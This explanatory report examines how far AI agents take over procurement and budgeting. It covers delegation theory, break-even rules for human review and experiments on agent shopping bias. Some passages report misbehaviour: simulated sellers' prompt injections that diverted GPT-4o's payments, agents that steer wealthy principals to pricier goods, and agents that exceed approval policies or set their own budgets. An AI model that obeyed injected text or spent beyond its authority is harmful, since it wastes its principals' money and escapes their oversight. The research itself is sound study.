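# How far AI agents take over procurement and budget allocation from human buyers

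## The steps of a purchase and what handing one over means

Procurement is an organisation's buying of goods and services, from stating a need to paying the invoice. People have mostly done this work themselves, using software to keep records and, later, to reorder stock or run auctions. An AI agent is a newer kind of software that runs on a language model, pursues a goal over several steps, and can act, for example by placing an order or paying for it. Vendors now sell agents that compare bids, bargain with suppliers and draft orders, and some large companies use them. It is hard to say how much of the buying these agents have taken over, because different people are responsible for different steps of a purchase, and a firm can hand over one step while keeping the next.

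### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a firm needs 40 office chairs and has $10,000 for them, or $250 a chair. The requester, usually the manager of the team that is short of chairs, notices the need and specifies it (adjustable chairs, delivered before the new staff start) in a purchase requisition. Microsoft's *Describe the procure-to-pay process* defines this as the internal document that authorises the purchasing department to buy. Any employee can usually write one. The budget holder, who answers for the department's money, confirms that the $10,000 is there. A buyer in the purchasing department finds sellers, compares their offers and bargains over price and delivery. An approver agrees to the purchase before it binds the firm, and the buyer sends the order. When the chairs arrive, someone counts them, and accounts payable, the office that settles invoices, pays the seller. The budget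 holder then decides what to do with any money left over and, for a repeat purchase such as a cleaning contract, whether to renew.

Institutions differ in the details. In the University of South Carolina's *Procure-to-Pay Business Cycle (Purchases Requiring a PO)*, a flowchart from the controller's office, departmental staff approve the requisition, and then a buyer chooses the procurement method, obtains the goods and approves the order. The chart has a branch at $10,000 and a second approver, presumably for orders of that amount or more, so the chairs would need one more signature. Software then compares the order, receipt and invoice (a three-way match) and sends any mismatch back to the requester. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) lists eight steps. The requester does two, writing the requisition and recording the receipt. Approvers do one, and central finance departments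 do four, including sourcing and payment.

An agent can go wrong in specifying a purchase, before it has contacted a single seller. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests this by having an agent pick one of four suppliers for an order of 40 to 100 units. The right answer is the supplier with the lowest landed cost (quantity times unit price, plus shipping) among those that deliver in time, but the agent starts without knowing the buyer's delivery limit. The suppliers deliver in 4, 8, 12 and 16 days, and the limit is 6, 10 or 14 days, so one, two or three of them qualify. If the three limits are equally likely, an agent that took the cheapest quote regardless of delivery time would be right about half the time (the average of 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4), however well it compared prices. To do better, it has to find the limit in a packet of documents or ask a person, who is not always available and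 answers at most one question per period.

### Performing a step and having authority over it

Long before AI agents, economists had an explanation for dividing these steps among different people. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into initiation (proposing a use of resources), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring how the decision-makers did and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations separate management from control wherever the people who manage decisions do not bear much of the financial result. The owner of a small firm can propose, approve and pay for the chairs herself because she loses her own money on a bad deal, whereas an employee in purchasing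 spends someone else's.

An AI agent also spends other people's money, and it has none of its own to lose. Any loss falls on its principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends and whose interests it should serve. Fama and Jensen's reasoning would let an agent propose and carry out purchases, provided that someone or something else ratifies and monitors them. This check need not always be done by a person. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, has managers consider separating authority over transactions from custody of the assets and from the accounting. But GAO also considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. No single party should control every critical stage, as an agent would if it could use one login to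 pick the chair seller, issue the order, record the delivery and release the payment.

Being able to perform a step is therefore different from being allowed to perform it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weaker one can run alone on a narrow task. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a paper on governing agents, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that could finish its task and still break the approval policy or exceed its access rights. The paper proposes making the agent stop when a request passes a spending threshold and wait for a token recording who approved the purchase and when.

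### Four degrees of handover

A firm can hand over any step of a purchase to one of four degrees.

1. The software advises. It lists five chair sellers or suggests asking for a discount, and the buyer does the rest.
2. The software prepares, and a person approves each purchase. The order for 40 chairs is ready to send, but nothing binds the firm until the approver agrees.
3. The software acts alone within limits. It may buy furniture for up to $10,000 from sellers on an approved list, and nobody looks at the individual order beforehand.
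4. The software sets the limits. It decides that furniture should get $14,000 this year, or that a new seller may join the list.

The degrees apply to individual steps, so one purchase can mix them. Software might find sellers on its own, advise on how they compare, and prepare an order for someone to approve.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a catalogue of corporate agents, includes several at the first two degrees. Among its sourcing agents, one compares bids, one recommends negotiation moves, and one drafts the document that invites sellers to bid. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, goes a little further. Its ordering agent takes in stock levels and demand forecasts, compares suppliers, and drafts purchase orders for a person to review and approve. But the paper describes each draft as going to the reviewer and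 to the agent that transmits orders at the same time. If transmission waits for the reviewer, the system is at the second degree. If it doesn't, the reviewer can only override (change a decision the software has already made), and the system is at the third.

The second degree can also gradually become the third without any change to the software. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that only need sign-off, because users who have stopped paying attention approve things they did not mean to. Someone with 300 orders to approve may be approving them in name only.

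The third degree has an old human precedent. US federal buyers have a micro-purchase threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). According to NCMBC's *FAR Thresholds Are Changing on October 1, 2025*, the change lets staff place more very small orders with purchase cards or simple procedures, without formal competition. The 40 chairs are now well below the threshold. A clerk who buys them this way acts alone within a spending limit, which is a rule someone else set in advance on the amount, category or seller.

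"Fully autonomous" buying usually means this third degree too. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) sorts companies into assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous stages. It puts the shipping company Maersk in the middle stage because a human expert approves the final agreement, and Walmart in the last because its software negotiates replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval. Even the last stage runs "within guardrails". Software that chose its own guardrails would be at the fourth degree, and none of the paper's examples does that.

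Older scales of automation have more levels. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list has ten, from full human control to a computer that decides everything, although *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of them in the data-analysis systems it covered. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He plots automation and human control separately and argues that a good design can have a high degree of both. Purchasing supports his argument to some extent, since a firm that automates every furniture order under a strict limit may control its spending better than one where each manager buys chairs with a company card.

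### Setting a budget and allocating it

Setting a budget means deciding how much may be spent and for what purpose. Allocating a budget means dividing money among uses, or moving it between them, within a total that someone else has set. If the chairs cost $9,200 of the $10,000 furniture budget, an agent that moves the remaining $800 to desk lamps is allocating. An agent that raises the furniture budget to $14,000 without asking anyone is setting a budget, which is the fourth degree.

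Firms that automate negotiation seem to have people set the goals and limits. In the companies that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* covers, the heads of business units still define requirements, desired terms and budgets. They and the buyers also choose the trade-offs that the negotiating software may offer, such as earlier payment for a lower price, and the buyer steps out only after that. The line between setting a budget and spending it is less firm than the definitions suggest, however. An agent that can move money freely among chairs, lamps and laptops decides in practice how much goes to each, leaving people to set only the total.

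### Why small purchases go first

Companies often begin the handover with tail spend, the many purchases and suppliers that together cost a lot but are each too small for a human buyer to negotiate. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that major suppliers typically account for 20% of a company's suppliers and 80% of its procurement budget. Roland Berger's *Unlocking the hidden value in tail spend* (2026) gives a similar split, with 80–90% of vendors often accounting for only about 20% of spending.

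The chairs show why buyers rarely bargain over the tail. A 5% discount on $10,000 saves $500. If a buyer's day costs the firm, say, $500, one day of haggling uses up the whole gain. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that about a fifth of Walmart's 100,000-plus suppliers had standard terms that often went unnegotiated, because extra human buyers would have cost more than they gained. Software can make these negotiations worthwhile because each additional one costs very little, and a mistake on one small order does limited damage.

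*From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) reports that tail-spend records tend to have duplicate suppliers, inconsistent descriptions, missing category codes and one-off purchases, which lead AI tools to misclassify purchases or recommend savings that don't exist. The purchases that a firm risks least by handing over are therefore also the ones where the software has the least reliable data.

### Fixed rules, optimising algorithms and AI agents

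People use "AI" for three different things in purchasing. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions written out in full, such as ordering ten chairs from the usual seller when fewer than five spares remain. TechTarget's *Compare AI agents vs RPA* recommends this kind, called robotic process automation (RPA), for repetitive work with predictable inputs and no decisions to make. Forecasting and optimising algorithms work with numbers. One might estimate next quarter's need for chairs from past hiring, then calculate which order size costs least, including storage and delivery. Such a program can do that calculation very well and still be unable to handle a seller's email asking which armrests the firm wants. An AI agent can read the email, answer it and make a counter-offer. Agents are more flexible than RPA, but TechTarget's comparison also describes them as more experimental and more error-prone.

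Rules, forecasts and agents also fail differently. A rule fails on cases its writer didn't foresee, and a forecast fails when the future stops resembling the past. An agent can misread a request or invent a fact, which is one of Romano's reasons for keeping human review. Evidence about one kind is therefore weak evidence about another, and systems like *Flowr*, which feeds a forecast into a language model, need to be evaluated on both the forecast and the model.

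Labels don't help much in telling deterministic negotiation software from language-model agents. In 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review described negotiation chatbots at Walmart and Maersk as deterministic, meaning they could not produce surprise results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Walmart's system as a set of language-model agents. Both descriptions may have been accurate when published, but a savings figure from the earlier software is weak evidence of how a language model bargains.

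### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments can show what an agent is able to do. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer who privately knows the demand bargains over a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. The design deliberately leaves out the approval layers, cost databases and human sign-off that surround such systems in companies. This is the right way to isolate bargaining skill, but it means that the losses from the agents' errors are not those a firm with such safeguards would suffer.

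Deployments show what firms let software do. A company that drops human approval for a class of purchases is risking its own money on the judgement that software can handle them. But companies choose which purchases to hand over, and presumably start with the ones they expect to go well, so good results there don't show that software would do as well on the purchases they held back.

Surveys record what firms say, usually about their use of AI. Romano cites data from the software vendor Suplari in which 47% of respondents use AI five days a week and 10% never do. A buyer who has a chatbot summarise a contract every morning belongs to the 47% but has handed over no authority. In Deloitte figures that Romano also reproduces, the most common use of generative AI among chief procurement officers, at about 38%, is a spending dashboard, which belongs to the first degree.

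Company policies and laws determine who is responsible for a purchase. Revilla and Saenz say that if an AI tool wrongly assesses a supplier, the company is responsible, not the software. If an agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40, the firm still has to deal with the seller, and its own policy should determine which manager has to explain the mistake. Even when a policy requires a person to approve orders, that person may not read them.

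## Economic theory on when to delegate spending

A firm that buys chairs through software faces a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another and the two differ in their interests or information. Jensen and Meckling named the resulting losses "agency costs" in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their three components to AI agents. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent, the agent spends money on reassuring the principal, and some loss remains because the agent still makes choices the principal would not. Giving the agent wider powers lowers the cost of monitoring because the principal reviews less, but more actions can then go wrong.

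### What the principal cannot specify, observe or punish

The usual worry with human buyers is self-interest. A buyer may pick the seller who is easiest to deal with, or the one who might hire him next year. AI agents don't have these motives, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people still can't be sure what an AI system is optimising, because they can't write down everything they want from it, much as they can't write a contract that covers every case. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a manager leaving out something that matters, such as that the chairs have to fit under the existing desks, and the agent misreading what she did write. They expect the number of attributes that matter to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. By that reasoning, printer paper is easier to delegate than chairs,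 and chairs are much easier than an accounting system.

The principal also can't see everything the agent does. An agent reads sellers' pages that nobody at the firm looks at, and it may act on information the firm would have rejected. If the firm rents the agent, it may not know how much work went into the answer either. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a provider that privately chooses which AI model to run and how much computing to use on a task, and derives the payment contract that serves the client best when those choices are hidden. The paper's main model assumes the client can check the result at no cost, which is a large assumption in purchasing, where finding out whether $230 was a good price for a chair can take as much work as finding the chair.

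Some failures can be detected only by comparing many orders. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as a pattern in which an agent recommends more expensive products to principals it infers to be wealthy, without being asked to. The definition requires a systematic link between inferred wealth and recommended price, but not intent. Something similar could happen to a firm that tells its agent about the $250 limit and keeps getting chairs at $245, though each order would look fine on its own.

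The third gap is punishment. The risk of losing a bonus, a job or a good reputation keeps most human buyers careful. A firm can switch an agent off, but there is little reason to think this threat deters the agent in the same way. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adds that people can create and end agents at will, so agents may lack the stable reputation that makes a promise credible. Hadfield and Koh consider making agents legal persons that others could sue, but this would work only if the agents had assets for a court to seize. Without such a change, incentives have to target the people and companies around the agent.

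### Formal and real authority

One of those people is the approver, whose signature looks like control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever is better informed. In their model, the principal studies the options and becomes informed with probability *E*, in which case she picks the one that is best for her, worth *B*. If she learns nothing, the agent is informed with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite, worth α*B* to her. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her own research, her expected payoff is

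*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the best chair deal would save the firm $1,000, the approver has time to look into one order in ten (*E* = 0.1), and the agent nearly always finds something (*e* = 0.95) that is 80% as good as the best deal (α = 0.8). The expected saving is $784, of which $684 comes from deals the agent in effect chose. The approver could reject any of them, but in this model it is sensible for her to sign when she knows nothing about the alternatives, because the offer probably saves $800. An approver who signs whatever the agent proposes keeps formal authority but loses real authority.

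Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and software that drafts 300 orders a day creates both for the manager approving them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points to a subtler way authority can shift, through the choice of options. An agent that narrows 200 chairs to a shortlist of three makes a bigger decision than the manager who then picks one.

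A firm can also let the agent act first and keep the right to reverse its decisions. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation". Because reversing a decision is costly, the firm steps in only when the loss from letting it stand would be substantial. This is the third degree of handover with an override. A firm can also take the override away from its staff, as Amazon did with some of its buyers.

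Their model favours delegating decisions that matter little to the principal and those where she can trust the agent. They note that firms very often leave purchasing to division managers, whereas decisions that affect the rest of the firm tend to stay at the centre. Setting budgets seems to belong with the latter, since an extra $4,000 for furniture has to come out of another department's budget. Part of their case for delegation is that people investigate harder when nobody can overrule them, which doesn't carry over to software because an AI agent needs no such encouragement.

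People working alongside an AI may need more motivation. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuild the model with an AI that finds the principal's best option with probability *E* at no extra cost, and a human whose effort is costly. As the AI improves, the human makes less effort and is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". With their simplest cost function and α = 0.9, an AI that succeeds less than about 89% of the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whoever has the final say. This version favors people by assuming that an employee with no AI always finds a good option. The basic model also favors the AI by assuming that it either finds the best option or makes no recommendation, so it never confidently recommends a bad option. These assumptions make the size of the effect less believable than its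 direction.

Careless checking can even be in the employee's interest. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the output. In their illustrative numbers, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker and 26 points more to the institution. If the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and doing the task himself takes effort worth 2 points, he hands it over, because he saves that effort and loses only 1.4 points in expected results. The institution loses 2.6 points in expected results and recovers only 0.6 from the saved effort, because it bears just 30% of that burden. Huang and colleagues also find that two approvers who differ only slightly in their ability to catch errors can behave very differently, with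 one checking properly and the other not at all.

### When a review pays for itself

If attention is this scarce, a firm should spend it where it earns the most. Let *p* be the chance that an order is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of wrong orders a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review. A review then saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, and it is worth doing when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

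Suppose the agent gets 3% of orders wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each review costs $30 in staff time. Reviewing every order breaks even if the average error would lose the buyer $30 / (0.8 × 0.03), or $1,250.

*L* is the loss from a mistaken order, not the order's price. If the firm can return the wrong chairs for a 15% fee, it loses $1,500 on a mistaken $10,000 order, and a review is only just worthwhile. If the seller won't accept returns, the same review saves $240 on average. On a $400 order of desk lamps, the firm would typically lose at most $400, so a $30 review would save at most $9.60 on average. The rule therefore favours handing small purchases to software first, even where nobody would have haggled over them.

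Formal work from 2026 gives nearly the same rule. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends review when the probability that the software is right falls below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. This is equivalent to the break-even rule if reviewers only remove errors, but *r* can also include errors they introduce. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) lets the agent decide whether to ask for review and assumes that the human is always right. The agent should then proceed only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 97.6% for a $30 review and a $1,250 loss. This rule depends on the agent's confidence matching its accuracy. An agent that is 99% confident but right 95% of the time would skip the $30 review and lose $62.50 on average.

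The cost of a review includes the reviewer's wage and, in *Queue & AI* (2026), the delay to everything else waiting for the same person. If that delay costs $20 per review, *c* rises from $30 to $50 and the threshold rises to about $2,080. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that verification will become the main constraint, because the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. With *c* at $30, better agents also raise the threshold (to $3,750 if *p* falls to 1%), as do worse reviewers (to $5,000 if *d* is 20%). Poor reviewing would be an odd reason to review less, since the firm could presumably ask for fewer and more careful reviews.

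The last check does not have to be done by a human. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct errors or introduce them, and whoever has the higher ratio of corrections to new errors should go later. For example, a person might fix 80% of wrong orders but spoil 5% of good ones, while a program fixes 60% and spoils 1%. If 10% of orders start out wrong, about 5.7% end up wrong if the person goes last, and about 3.5% if the program does.

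The break-even rule gives badly wrong answers when errors are not independent. Suppose an agent places 5,000 small orders a year, 3% of them overpay by $40, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Reviewing one order saves 96 cents on average and costs $30, so no order is worth reviewing. This is right if the errors are independent, because the firm loses about $6,000 a year on 150 bad orders, while reviewing every order would cost $150,000. Suppose instead there is a 3% chance of a single fault, such as reading the price of a box as the price of one item, that affects all 5,000 orders. The average loss is still $6,000, but it now comes from a 3% chance of losing $200,000. Reviewing the first order is then worth 0.8 × 0.03 × $200,000, or $4,800, because a fault caught there can be fixed before it affects the rest.

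The firm should therefore check a few orders early, and a few more whenever the software or a seller's price list changes, even though no single order is worth the reviewer's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* argues that automated bargaining spreads systematic errors across transactions as readily as it spreads gains. The simplest example is an agent that pays the same invoice wrongly every month. Hadfield and Koh extend this concern to the whole market, because many firms may run copies of the same agent and their mistakes would not average out.

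### Cheaper markets and more crowded ones

Delegation also changes which purchases are worth making. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. Someone has to learn the prices, negotiate, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents could perform these tasks at very low marginal cost. Agents would replace some human intermediaries and, perhaps more importantly, take on work nobody would otherwise attempt, such as negotiating for a day over $500. Standard bargaining theory assumes that people are impatient because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can open talks months earlier, run many at once and keep going.

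If agents let every firm request quotes with no effort, a firm may ask 200 chair sellers instead of three, and sellers then have to work out which requests are serious. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to hiring, where AI-written applications can flood employers and make the right candidate harder to find. One remedy is to charge for attention. Cloudflare, an internet company, already lets website owners bill agents for reading their pages. Sellers would also need to verify that an agent represents a real buyer, which would require new identity and reputation systems.

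Easier search may not bring prices together either. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could widen the differences by matching buyers more closely to specialised products, while sellers make their prices harder to compare. In the model that Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) present in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, consumers benefit when a given depth of search becomes easier, but more informative search can hurt them in the long run if the market has only aggregate feedback on what people inspected and bought.

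Hadfield and Koh also expect transaction costs to fall, but they are less certain how this will affect the size of firms. Lower transaction costs should lead firms to buy more and make less, but agents may also make it easier to coordinate work inside a company, which would let companies grow. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts smaller firms, though governance rules and the cost of replacing record systems keep some work in-house. Hadfield and Koh also see a risk that bargaining between agents will fail. A principal usually does better with a patient negotiator, and it is easy to design a software agent to be patient. But if the buyer and the seller both instruct their agents to hold out for 90% of the gain from a trade, there is no deal and both lose.

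Bryan (2025) argues in a published reply, *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, that the gains will arrive much later than the technology. Suppose a car maker wants its agent to source a part. The agent needs information from employees whose careers depend on the choice and who will try to influence it. The agent might then negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, and Bryan asks who would sign a document that no human can understand. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) finds the same gap in transaction-cost theory, which compares the cost of doing work inside and outside the firm but doesn't settle who is accountable for an action shared between software and several companies.

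### From tool to representative to target

In these accounts, software begins as the buyer's tool, producing a shortlist for a person to choose from. When it commits the money itself, it becomes the buyer's representative and also a potential target for sellers' persuasion.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shift from an AI assistant that shortlists products to an agent that buys them, in a market with three sellers who set prices. The assistant's shortlist always contains the best product for the buyer, but the buyer may still pick whichever one catches the eye. When the agent buys directly, eye-catching presentation no longer affects sales or prices. This result assumes that the agent always picks the best product for the buyer.

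Whether an AI agent represents the buyer depends partly on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent the user brings with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the marketplace lends to the user for the visit. The borrowed agent has better access to the marketplace's data, but it may steer purchases in the marketplace's favour.

They also expect capable agents to resist nudges and empty advertising, but predict that platforms will learn to present information in ways that influence agents. The prediction about platforms looks more likely to be right. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites tests in which changes to ratings, product order and the wording of a nudge produced large and predictable shifts in what several AI models chose.

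Sellers' spending to win over a buyer's agent does not necessarily harm the buyer. In *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026), sellers pay for the computing an agent uses to inspect their products. When that computing gets cheaper, agents inspect more, good matches become more likely, and both buyers and sellers gain. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a reply to Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild draws the line between spending on better products and better-informed agents and paying for preferred access that has nothing to do with what the buyer wants.

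Sellers can also delegate to AI agents. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) studies a seller's pricing agent facing a buyer's agent and finds that verification restores trade only if it covers the point in dispute. For example, proof that the seller's software followed its discount policy doesn't show whether a chair is worth $230 to the buyer.

### What the theory leaves open

The theories differ on where agents should be adopted first. Shahidi and colleagues point to high-stakes markets and markets where comparing offers takes great effort, including purchasing between businesses. The break-even rule favors small orders. Rothschild's distinction between assisting with a purchase and transacting on someone's behalf resolves much of the conflict. A firm can gain a lot from an agent's research on a $2 million contract without letting it sign, while also letting it complete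 small orders, such as lamps, for which research matters less. Rothschild expects low-stakes, high-volume transactions to matter more once firms redesign their work around agents.

No model supplies values for *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*, so a firm has to estimate them for its own purchases, and they change with each new version of the software. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about its performance accumulates, instead of fixing it in advance. But that evidence comes largely from checking the AI's orders. A firm that stops reviewing orders under $1,250 also stops learning how often they are wrong, unless it still checks a sample of them.

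An agent's error rate also means little unless it is compared with the human buyer's. Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with a near-omniscient ideal instead of the people they would assist or replace. An agent that gets 3% of orders wrong is better than a buyer who gets 5% wrong but worse than one who gets 1% wrong.

Theory doesn't determine who keeps the savings either. A buyer's agent that finds cheaper chairs saves the firm money, but a seller's agent that infers the firm's $250 limit can raise the price toward it, and the provider of the buyer's agent can raise its fee. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

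## Experiments on comparing products and suppliers

The prediction that eye-catching presentation will stop affecting sales depends on agents always picking the best product for the buyer. Researchers can test this by showing an agent several offers and changing one detail at a time. Most researchers have used consumer goods, whose details are easy to control. Only a few have had an agent choose suppliers for an organisation.

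### A mock shop with eight products

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and first reported results in August 2025. The shop showed eight products of one kind, such as office lamps or staplers, in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one. For each of eight categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly attached "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" tags (an endorsement by the shop) and scarcity tags. Because better products were no more likely to get a tag, product quality can't explain a tag's effect.

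To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ, which depends on its price, rating, reviews, tags and position, and the agent picks that product with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ).

For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 points of rating adds 0.83 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.3. This would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 20.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other changes and models, each starting from 10%.

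| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible buyer would. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, and it reduced Gemini's purchases slightly more than the "Sponsored" tag did. A seller with the "Overall Pick" tag could charge 65% more when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, or 138% more when Gemini was, and sell as often as without the tag. The endorsement may indicate quality, but probably not enough to justify such large premiums.

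Position also affected which products the models chose. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving up a row made up for roughly a doubling of the price, but for Gemini it made up for only a 17% increase. The effect of position complicates the finding on sponsorship. The sponsored label reduces a product's sales at any given position, but sellers buy advertisements partly to get a better position.

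The researchers then replaced the web page with a plain text list, which is closer to how a purchasing system would supply quotes. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position in the list, and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When they were also told to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. A firm can therefore change the weight an agent gives to price by writing a better instruction, but to reduce position bias it would do better to shuffle the quotes and run the comparison several times.

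Human shoppers also respond to rankings and badges, and this study doesn't compare agents with them. MIT Media Lab researchers included a human baseline in ABxLab, where they ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 agents. They found that order, rating, price and nudges largely determined the agents' choices, and that the agents followed simple, brittle rules.

### Simple choices and rewritten descriptions

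Some of the mock shop's tests had an obvious right answer. When eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 63.7% of the time. Picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 0.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 failed 9.3% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models did not always do better, however. When one product had a rating 0.1 points higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to pick it in 6.7% of trials, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, failed in 28.7%.

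In some failures, the model misread the page as showing eight identical products. In others, it identified the cheapest product but rejected it, for instance because another had the "standard" price. A person could easily catch the second kind of error by reading the agent's explanation, but would have to look at the offers themselves to catch the first.

Sellers can also take advantage of how agents choose. In another test, Besbes and colleagues gave a second AI model the page and the current market shares, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product, its price and its rating stayed the same. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. Among the rest, a mousepad gained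 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and a pack of toilet paper gained 15.4 with Claude. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time, so the gains might shrink if competitors did the same.

### Markets with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which customers' agents buy through conversation instead of a shop page. They search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay, while other agents reply on the businesses' behalf. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one setting and contractors in the other.

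A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes every requested item and every required feature, such as a contractor's background-checked crew. A purchase that meets this standard is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the average price is $20, an agent that pays $18 for a suitable purchase gains $22 for its customer, and one that pays $15 for an unsuitable purchase loses $15.

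When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Even then, the proprietary models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring the other requirements.

Giving the agents more options made their choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted all of them, did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses fill the agent's working memory and also send early offers, which the agent accepts. If so, a firm whose agent gets quotes from 200 chair sellers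 instead of three could buy worse chairs.

Agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and setting. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme. With contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models, perhaps because the list only showed whom to contact.

These percentages don't measure how much money is lost by taking the first acceptable offer, since later offers may be no better. But the habit gives sellers a reason to invest in fast replies instead of lower prices. Purchasing departments have long dealt with this problem by collecting bids until a deadline and opening them together. An agent that sees all the bids at once can't favour the fastest seller, although it may still favour the bid at the top of the list.

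Some of the simulated businesses also lied in their descriptions. They claimed awards and certificates they didn't have, invented reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or included text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's agent (a prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, whereas prompt injections often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business.

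### Whether newer models choose better

The effect sizes from the mock shop were measured on models from mid-2025. Besbes and colleagues have since tested three models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Agents have become better at choosing when one product is clearly best, but a product's position still strongly affects their choices, and this effect differs between versions of the same company's model. A model update can also shift sales from one product to another even when nothing in the shop has changed. A firm that upgrades its purchasing agent may therefore change suppliers without anyone deciding to.

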